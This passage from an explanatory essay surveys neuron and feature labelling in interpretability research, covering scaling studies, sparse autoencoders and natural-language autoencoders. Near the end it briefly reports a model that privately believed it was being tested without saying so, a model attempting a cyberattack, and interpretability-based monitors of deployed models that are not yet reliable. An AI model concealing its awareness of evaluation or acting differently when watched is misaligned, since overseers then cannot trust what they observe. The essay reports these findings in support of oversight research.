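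How much data we need also depends on how complicated the neuron's behaviour is. Suppose each of 100 objects may or may not be in a picture, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations. If a neuron responds to one object regardless of what else is there, a modest number of varied pictures can show which one it is. If it responds only to two particular objects together, there are 4,950 possible pairs, which is still manageable. But if it responds only to ten particular objects together, there are 17 trillion possibilities, and a researcher could easily never come across the right one. Olah's argument is therefore much more worrying for neurons that depend on specific combinations than for simpler ones, such as a neuron that detects full stops.

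Even if we start from the parameters, we still need to know what the neurons do. Olah says that we can understand a parameter only if we understand the activations it connects. A weight of 0.8 between two neurons means little until we know what both of them respond to, just as a line of code that adds 5 to *x* means little until we know what *x* is. Researchers often learn what neurons respond to from top examples. Olah also says that the activations have to break down into pieces that we can understand separately, which polysemantic neurons make much harder. I therefore read his argument more as a reason not to rely on examples alone than as a reason to do without them.

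### How much is there to describe?

The comments on Sharkey's agenda contain a related disagreement about how long a complete description of a network would have to be. Sharkey wants descriptions that are accurate and short. The parameters are a perfectly accurate description of the network, but they are extremely long, and a reader can't learn from them what any of the numbers mean.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks a full explanation probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, he expects a manual of around 10 terabytes, or about 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might reduce this by a factor of 100. Sharkey thought this was reasonable, but suggested that AI systems could do most of the work and that some purposes require much less than a full explanation. For example, checking a model for deception might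 involve explaining only 0.0001% of it. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 8,000 parameters, fewer than a single neuron has, so he presumably didn't mean the number literally.

Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether sparse autoencoders make the description any shorter. They let us describe each input with fewer active features, but they add many more features in total and lose some accuracy. He said that if losing accuracy is acceptable, we could also get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

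Sharkey replied that we need to describe what the network does on a dataset, not just the network itself, because with superposition a network can do different computations depending on which features are present in the input. The network and dataset together are much larger than the network alone. A smaller network that performed equally well wouldn't help, because it would presumably rely more on superposition, and there would be about as much behaviour to describe.

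Another commenter objected that the network and dataset together are larger than the network alone by only a constant factor, since developers train models on perhaps 20 tokens per parameter. Sharkey answered that he thinks of the description's size as growing with the size of the network multiplied by the size of the dataset, since the description he has in mind records how each piece of data interacts with each weight to produce each activation.

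I think they are both right, but about different quantities. Take a tiny network with 10 parameters and a dataset of 200 tokens. Storing both takes 210 numbers, or 21 times the size of the network. Listing how every token interacts with every parameter takes 10 × 200 = 2,000 entries, or 200 times the size of the network. If we double the network and the dataset, storing both takes 420 numbers, still 21 times the size of the network, but the list grows to 8,000 entries, or 400 times its size.

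The long list contains no new information, because anyone with the network and the data can recalculate it. But recalculating it takes an amount of computation proportional to *P* times *T*, as in the formula for the pass. Sharkey's view is therefore a better guide to how much computation is needed, though the commenter's is better for estimating storage.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters also varies between models. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, gives 22.4 for LLaMA-65B. GLM-130B, with 130 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens, had about 3. Developers can also train a small model on far more data than the rule recommends, so that it performs well and still takes little compute to run.

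Nobody would want to read either the stored numbers or the long list. Sharkey hopes for a description that reuses the same parts, so that a new text adds little if it only combines parts of the network's behaviour that we have already described. If every text needs its own explanation, the description keeps growing with the dataset. Jenner wasn't sure that this idea is clear enough yet, because it depends on what counts as a part, when a part counts as active, and how we are allowed to compress the result. Sharkey said he would also like a more formal version but wasn't well placed to produce one. Gross suggests in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies* that an explanation could be a formal proof about how the network behaves on the dataset; we can at least measure the length of a proof.

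We can compare Greenblatt's estimate with the labels that already exist. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 gigabytes, so his manual would fill about 16,000 books the length of *Moby-Dick*, or 160 with the help of human concepts. The labels from Choi and colleagues' explainer average 26 tokens. At two labels per neuron and about four characters per token, the labels for the whole network would fill roughly 95 such books. That is close to the lower estimate of 160, but the labels leave out a lot of what the neurons respond to and don't describe how the neurons are connected. A manual that covered all of this would be longer, and we don't know by how much.

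## Are neurons harder to label in larger models?

There is little evidence that neurons get easier to label as networks grow, and some evidence that they get harder. People found the neurons of newer and larger image networks no easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014. In language models, OpenAI's labels scored lower as the models got larger. But a weak explainer or simulator can also lower the score, so this result is harder to interpret.

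Researchers had reasons to hope that neurons would be easier to label in larger models. A larger network has more neurons, so it could represent more features with their own neurons instead of in superposition. Networks trained on more pictures also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognise.

### Testing people on nine image networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this hope in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed each participant nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then had to choose which of two new pictures activates the unit more, rather than write a label. If the strongly activating pictures all show wheels and the new ones show a bicycle and a lake, the bicycle is the obvious choice. Someone who guesses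 will be right half the time.

The nine networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Seven were trained on about a million pictures, and the other two on 400 million. The researchers tested 767 units, some of which were outputs of normalisation layers and not neurons in the sense used here. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

People were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the smallest network in the study. Units were no easier to understand in networks with more parameters or in those trained on 400 times as many images.

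The comparison of training sets doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two networks trained on 400 million pictures also learned a different task, matching pictures with captions. The largest network had only about 6% as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

The 80% also overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the new pictures came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme pictures. People did much worse even when the strongly activating picture was at the 99th percentile, meaning that only about 1% of pictures activate the unit more. Units that were easy in the original test weren't reliably easy in the harder one.

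### A problem with the two-picture test

People can sometimes choose the right picture without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what activates it. People still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they could rule out the new picture that resembled the weakly activating examples.

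| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the original study | 83% | 80% |
| Correct answers with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23 | 26 |

ResNet-50 had a higher original score than ViT-B/32, but a lower one once we subtract the score people get without useful examples. Differences of a few points between networks are therefore unreliable. The original study could have missed a small benefit from scale, though a large one probably would have shown up.

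Colin and colleagues replaced the test with one in which people click on the part of a new picture where they expect a feature to be active. They tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons, but their results cover a smaller and a larger image classifier of the same type. The smaller network scored 80.3 and the larger one 86, where chance is 50. People's descriptions of a feature also agreed slightly more for the larger network.

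Four other networks, about as large as the larger network but built for general use rather than for one classification task, scored only between 71 and 79.7. The way a network was trained may therefore matter more than its size, and one pair of networks is too little evidence to show that size helps.

### An automated test of 835 networks

Testing every unit of a network with people would be very expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. For each new picture *q*, they calculate

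*s*(*q*) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

Suppose the bicycle has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the lake has 0.2 and 0.4. Their *s* values are then 0.3 and −0.2, so the bicycle leads by 0.5. A fixed formula turns this lead into a probability of choosing correctly, where a lead of 0 gives 0.5. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs.

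For single units, these scores correlated at 0.80 with people's results. The researchers estimated that the highest possible correlation was 0.82, because the human results are noisy. They also used the method to pick new units that it predicted would be especially easy or hard, and a new group of participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classified pictures more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.55. This counts against the hope that better networks would be easier to label, but it doesn't show that adding parameters makes units harder to understand, because accuracy isn't the same as size.

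The clearest units were about equally clear in all the networks. The networks differed mostly in their least clear units, and some had many units on which the method barely worked. Someone labelling one of those networks might still find plenty of good examples to publish, even though a larger share of the labels would be useless.

The researchers also followed one network, ResNet-50, through 100 passes over its training pictures. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns to detect colours and simple shapes, and later replaces these detectors with more complicated ones. The network's size didn't change, so size can't explain the decline. But every pass used the same pictures, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a larger training set.

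The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that a unit's top examples look alike, not that the unit has learned anything useful. The automated test is also modelled on the two-picture task, so it may have the same problem Colin and colleagues found.

### Are later layers to blame in language models?

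In 2023 OpenAI reported that its labelling method worked poorly for larger language models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Atkinson and Feucht say that scores drop steeply as the studied model grows. Scores also fell from layer to layer within GPT-2 XL, which fits OpenAI's suggestion about later layers.

But the suggestion holds only if a neuron's score depends on how many layers come before it. Suppose the average score is 0.30 in the first layer and falls by 0.005 with each layer after that. A model with 12 layers would then average about 0.27 and a model with 48 layers about 0.18, even though their first 12 layers were equally easy to label. If the score instead depended on relative position, and fell from 0.30 in the first layer to 0.07 in the last layer of both models, their averages would be the same. To find out which is right, we would need to compare the same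 layers in models of different sizes.

In image networks, later layers can be easier to label than earlier ones. *CoSy* (2024) tested several labelling methods on 50 neurons from each of several layers in the image classifier ResNet-18, and the labels generally scored higher in later layers. In the study of 835 image networks, scores fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose through most of the rest and dropped again at the end.

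The difference may arise because late neurons in an image classifier correspond closely to the classes, which people can see in the pictures, while late neurons in a language model help choose the next token, which isn't part of the text that activates them. For example, the meaning of the OLMo-7B neuron that promotes "again" was clearest in texts where "again" would be a good next word.

### Is it the neurons or the explainer?

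The lower scores could mean that neurons in larger models have no short description, or that GPT-4 failed to recognise what they do. A better explainer would help only in the second case.

There is some evidence that label quality depends partly on the neurons themselves. OpenAI got higher scores by changing the activation function of the models it studied, which changes the neurons. In *NeuronScope*, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about twice as many meanings on average as neurons in two smaller models, and a single label for a neuron with several meanings tends to be vague. But the three models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

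The explainer also matters. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), many of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons were too broad. OpenAI's scores rose with more capable explainers. *FADE* (2025) likewise found that stronger explainers wrote better descriptions of learned features, and that showing them more examples helped.

Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored well above OpenAI's for the smaller GPT-2 XL, which is the best reason to doubt that scores must fall as models grow. But the two teams used different simulators, so the comparison is rough. Choi and colleagues at Transluce also found that the best label's score rose in a very regular way with the number of attempts, so a low score may be partly due to the explainer having too few attempts.

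Changing the simulator while keeping the same neurons and labels can also raise the scores. When Chen replaced GPT-4 with Jev, most of the gain came from better predictions of which excerpts activate a neuron, rather than of which tokens within them do.

Researchers can also understand some neurons in a model of this size by studying a particular task. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that handle separate steps of a question, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. We can't infer from this how easy the other neurons are to label.

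A proper test would label neurons in several sizes of one model family, all trained on the same text, using the same explainer, simulator and kind of examples. It would then repeat the labelling with a stronger explainer. If the scores rose from 0.40 to 0.45 for the small model and from 0.20 to 0.40 for the large one, the first explainer would account for most of the original gap. If both rose by 0.05, the gap would more likely be due to the neurons.

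*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses part of this design. It gives two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the same ten examples and has Gemini Flash score both sets of labels. Using the same scorer separates the explainer's effect from the scorer's, although Gemini Flash might score its own labels too highly. None of these newer studies repeats OpenAI's comparison across model sizes.

### Guide Labs' scaling laws

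The company Guide Labs found a more encouraging trend, but in language models it had designed to be interpretable. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the results, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

Their models have a concept module between the transformer and the final step that scores the next token. The module rewrites the transformer's output as a sum:

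output = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The company annotated the training text using a library of more than 33,000 known concepts. The model learns the discovered concepts itself, and the remainder is whatever neither group captures. The final step is linear, so each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

To separate the effects of size and data, Madsen and colleagues trained several sizes of model at each of four computing budgets. Within one budget, a model with 1 billion parameters might train on 20 billion tokens and one with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion. For each measure of interpretability *m*, they fitted

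*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A* / *P*^α + *B* / *D*^β)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *e* is the value that *m* approaches as both grow. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise. A large α means that the benefit of adding parameters runs out quickly, and β does the same for data.

They also predicted the results for a model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, using a simpler formula based on total compute.

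| Measure | Improves mainly with | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts (lower is better) | parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | parameters | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the token scores that comes from concepts (higher is better) | both | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their human labels, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | training tokens | 3.87 | 3.77 |

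For the last measure, a language model rates how well a concept's label fits the tokens that the concept promotes most. Larger models separated the concepts better, while more training text brought the concepts closer to the names people had given them. The formula with separate terms for parameters and data accounted for 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for the formula that used only total compute. Some of that improvement is expected, because the first formula has five adjustable numbers and the second has three.

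The first three measures are close to what the models were directly trained to do, so it isn't very surprising that larger models do better on them. The match with human labels is more interesting because training doesn't directly reward it. Small models may also have been at a disadvantage because the library stays the same size, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues think this makes the smallest models worse at predicting text, and it could also exaggerate how much the other measures improve with size.

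This is a company's result about its own architecture, and it doesn't concern ordinary neurons. GPT-2 XL and Llama have no concept module, so the formulas can't predict how easy their neurons are to label. Steerling-8B does have ordinary neurons in the transformer that precedes its concept module, but none of the four measures tests whether anyone can understand them.

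## Does labelling learned features instead of neurons solve the problem?

Learned features are often easier to label than neurons, but researchers still label them from top examples, and some of the same errors recur. A learned feature is a combination of neurons that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. The autoencoder adds its own parameters and needs its own training data. In 2026 several researchers argued for going back to neurons, while Anthropic shifted its effort towards more immediate safety work, including tools that translate a network's activations into text.

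### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each neuron's activation can be a mixture. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list *x* of all the layer's activations at one token and calculates an activation for each learned feature:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Apart from subtracting a fixed list *b*, this is the same calculation that a ReLU neuron performs. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

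*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁ · *d*₁ + *f*₂ · *d*₂ + …

Here *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, a list with one number for each neuron. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

loss = Σ (*x* − *x̂*)² + λ · Σ *f*

The first sum is the reconstruction term, which is zero if the copy is perfect. The second is the sparsity term, which grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the sparsity term, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly by giving each neuron its own feature, which would explain nothing. The directions all have length 1, so training can't lower the sparsity term just by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions.

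Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "car" and (0.6, 0.8) for "clock". If the neurons' activations are 3 and 4, the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as either 3 × dog + 4 × car or 5 × clock. The sparsity term is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the clock. This is the right answer as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

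Training produces only numbers, so the learned features come without labels. To label one, a researcher still has to run a probe dataset through the network and the autoencoder, then read the texts where the feature is most active. The explainer and the simulator work the same way on features as on neurons.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team, at Anthropic, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Its features included ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements.

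A person scored both the features and the neurons without knowing which was which. According to Anthropic, the features scored much higher. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Labels written by a language model also predicted the features' activations better than the neurons'. Artificially activating a feature changed the model's output in predictable ways, which is evidence that a feature can be more than a theme in its top examples.

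The BERT study showed that people can find themes even in the top examples of random directions. But here the same rater found far less in the neurons than in the features, so the comparison is good evidence that the features were easier to understand. However, it comes from one very small network, and Anthropic's summary mentions only one rater.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train networks whose neurons would be clear from the start. They forced the networks to use very few neurons at a time, even just one, which makes superposition impossible. The neurons were still polysemantic. A small example explains why. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off:

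- **The neuron responds only to A.** The network predicts A's token perfectly, but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- **The neuron responds to A and B.** The network always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training moves the model towards it. An autoencoder is trained to minimise the squared error of its copy of the input, and Bricken and colleagues argue that this objective doesn't have the same problem.

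The researchers chose the number 4,096 rather than finding it by counting the features in the layer. Anthropic compares the number of features to a knob, since raising it turns a coarse view of the network into a finer one. So an autoencoder doesn't settle how finely to divide the world into features, and the same question made polysemantic neurons hard to count.

Anthropic found largely the same features in different models. But Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a later commentary on the field, reports that different teams got different results when they mapped the same model.

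### What this adds to the cost

An autoencoder for *n* neurons and *m* features has about 2 · *n* · *m* parameters, because each feature has one weight and one direction entry per neuron. For 512 neurons and 4,096 features, that is about 4.2 million. If the network has the usual four neurons for each entry of its residual stream, the MLP layer has about 131,000 weights, so the autoencoder is 32 times as large as the layer it explains. The version with 131,072 features is over 1,000 times as large.

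The autoencoder also needs training data, in addition to the probe dataset used for the labels. Finding a neuron's top examples requires storing only a few entries, but an autoencoder learns from the whole list of activations at every token. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting these lists for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Lists from a single layer for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

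This computation would have taken nearly a year at 100 tokens per second, the speed Goodfire gives for a simple program. Goodfire modified software built for serving large models and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could finish in six hours, using 480 GPU hours. The computation was therefore manageable, but the result covers only one layer, and every other layer would need its own activations and usually its own autoencoder.

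Goodfire says that larger models need more data because they represent more concepts and finer distinctions. It says tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful autoencoder on a smaller model, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, needs billions. Yet Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion samples for their one-layer network, more than Goodfire used for Kimi. They had found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. The amount of data needed evidently depends on both the size of the network and how good the features have to be.

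### Do features activate when they should?

A feature's top examples don't include the similar texts on which it stays inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such texts. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on a text similar to those that activate it, and estimate it like this:

1. **Collect examples.** Search 2 million tokens for places where the feature activates and keep 15 short excerpts. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours higher activations.
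2. **Write similar texts.** Ask GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, for ten new texts like these.
3. **Test them.** Run the new texts through the network and the autoencoder, and count the share that activate the feature.

The language model's prompt contains the excerpts but no label. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels in early experiments, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, because the labels were sometimes too general.

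The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. So an easily interpreted feature usually activates when it should, but not always.

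A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, people compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They judged all 16 texts written for other features to be unrelated or only weakly related. Most of the failures were therefore on texts that a reader would expect to activate the feature.

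The results leave out most of the features. Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples of each feature in 2 million tokens, which excluded features rarer than about one in 133,000 tokens. They also excluded features that often stopped activating in examples cut to a few words. Of 10,000 features sampled from the widest autoencoder, only 2,061 passed both filters. The rest are rarer or depend on longer contexts, and nobody knows how sensitive they are.

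### Why wider autoencoders can do worse

Average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including one meant to avoid the problems of scaling. The decline remained when they accounted for how often the features activate.

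One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. The example with the dog, the car and the clock also shows how this happens. Let the direction (1, 0) now stand for mathematics and (0, 1) for whatever distinguishes algebra from other mathematics. A text about algebra contains both, and the neurons' activations are 3 and 4. The penalty for using two features is 7λ, but the penalty for a single algebra feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is only 5λ. The autoencoder therefore learns the algebra feature, and the mathematics feature stays at zero on texts about algebra.

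The top examples of the mathematics feature would all be about mathematics, so a researcher who read them would find nothing wrong. But the same sparsity term that correctly selected the clock over a dog and a car has made this feature stay inactive on some mathematical text. Wider autoencoders have room for more specific features, which may be why their sensitivity is lower, but Tian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

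Features can also miss weak cases because the encoder can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose the clock feature must stay at zero for any dog or car with a strength of up to 5. It will then also miss every clock with a strength below about 3.6, whatever weights and threshold we choose. Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because it can process very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the network itself cannot use.

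More features also require more labels. Choi and colleagues paid about 2.3 cents per label for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. At that price, labelling a million features from one layer would cost about $23,000, slightly more than labelling every neuron in that model.

Tian and colleagues' test counts any activation above zero and doesn't show what else activates a feature, so a label based on the strongest activations may still be wrong for the weaker ones. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God". The feature might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. This account is second-hand and has no numbers, but it describes the same fault that audits found in neuron labels.

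### The case for going back to neurons

A learned feature only approximates what happens in the network, and the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no label. Neurons don't have this problem because they are parts of the network itself. The usual objection to using neurons is that too many of them take part in any one behaviour. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues challenged this with their study of singular and plural verbs, which also compared neurons with the features of published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B.

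They looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest group of neurons or features, that preserves the model's preference for the right verb. They measured how well a circuit does this by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. "Nothing" is the preference when every neuron or feature is set to its average activation, and "circuit" is the preference when only those outside the circuit are. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 4.6 for "circuit" and 1 for "nothing", the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9.

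Earlier comparisons made neurons look bad partly because they used the output of the MLP instead of the neurons themselves. By that point, the network has already combined the neurons into the entries of the residual stream, which have little reason to mean anything individually. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

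Circuits of learned features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons when Arora and colleagues chose which features or neurons to include with integrated gradients, a standard way of estimating each one's effect. This method moves an activation in steps from its value on one text to its value on another and averages its influence over those steps. The gap closed when they used RelP, which replaces the network's curved functions with straight-line approximations fitted to the text. RelP also takes one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

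Part of the apparent advantage of features therefore came from how researchers had measured neurons. But the tests used simple sentences made from four templates. A small circuit also isn't necessarily one that people can understand, since researchers could find the right 200 neurons and still label them incorrectly.

### Are neurons clean after all?

An October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project and now works at Goodfire, treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says that the figures depend on how far down the activation range one looks.

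On this view, many neurons that seem polysemantic have grown from one meaning into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A famous neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars may detect pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

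The same article reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% in 2023. The tools and the standard for a main meaning have changed since then, but the network hasn't. The blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A label such as "iy" would certainly fail on "do it yourself", whatever the neuron's history.

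*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents experimented on its neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison.

A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. Ablating the neuron causes damage, and the predicted activations repaired 73% of the most that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but say most have either one role or one that matters far more than the others.

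They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. This is encouraging for methods that start from top examples, and the effect is much more concentrated than in ResNet-50. But the top 3% of a billion tokens is 30 million tokens, so a reader who sees only the first twenty examples still knows very little about that range.

### How many neurons does a token need?

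Tigges and colleagues also set all but the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the experts that process each token to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether other models need equally few neurons. It measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep on each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

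| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12% once inneratom-ai included the expert that processes every token.

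Nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one token. Explaining a particular choice, such as between "is" and "are", takes far fewer neurons because most of the others matter for something else. Going back to labelling neurons removes the need for an autoencoder, but a complete account of what the network does with a text still gets longer as the network grows.

A neuron with several meanings may also cause less confusion than its top examples suggest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two unrelated kinds of text, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about the author of the fourth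 Gospel. Transluce's automatic label describes when the neuron activates and doesn't mention "John".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons, without an autoencoder, to detect harmful text and steer models. They chose the neurons with the help of top examples, labels and output effects. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

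### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a network has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks more tractable. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

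Lindsey also gives a practical reason for the change. More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. An investigator who wants to know why a model attempted a cyberattack needs to know what it was representing at that moment, and searching a list of a million features for the answer is slow. Autoencoder features also "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of such tools, so someone still has to interpret them.

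*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses words in place of learned features. One language model, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations from the residual stream and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction.

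This resembles the explainer and the simulator, but an explainer describes one neuron across many texts, while a verbalizer describes many numbers at one point in one text. The verbalizer needs no top examples, but it can't replace a neuron's label because it doesn't produce a list of the model's parts. The computation required depends on how many activations someone wants to read. The verbalizer is as large as the model, so writing 100 tokens about an activation takes roughly 100 times as much computation as the model needed to process the original token. That is reasonable for a suspicious conversation but a lot of computation for an entire dataset.

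The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. A description could contain a false statement that happens to help the reconstructor, much as a neuron's label can help a simulator in ways that people don't recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and they checked these findings with other methods.

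Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models are now based on tools of this kind. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

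## What can be learned about a neuron without a dataset?

A neuron's activation is a fixed function of its input, so researchers can study that function without searching a dataset for inputs that activate the neuron strongly. They can start from noise and change it step by step until the neuron activates strongly, or they can examine the neuron's weights. Images synthesized from noise haven't helped people understand neurons more than top dataset examples have, and the method works poorly on text. Weights look more promising for language models because they can reveal meanings that the top examples miss, but they don't show how often a neuron activates on real text.

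### Building an input that activates the neuron

Training changes a network's parameters. Synthesis keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input *x* instead, in small steps that raise the activation *a*:

new *x* = *x* + η · ∂*a*/∂*x*

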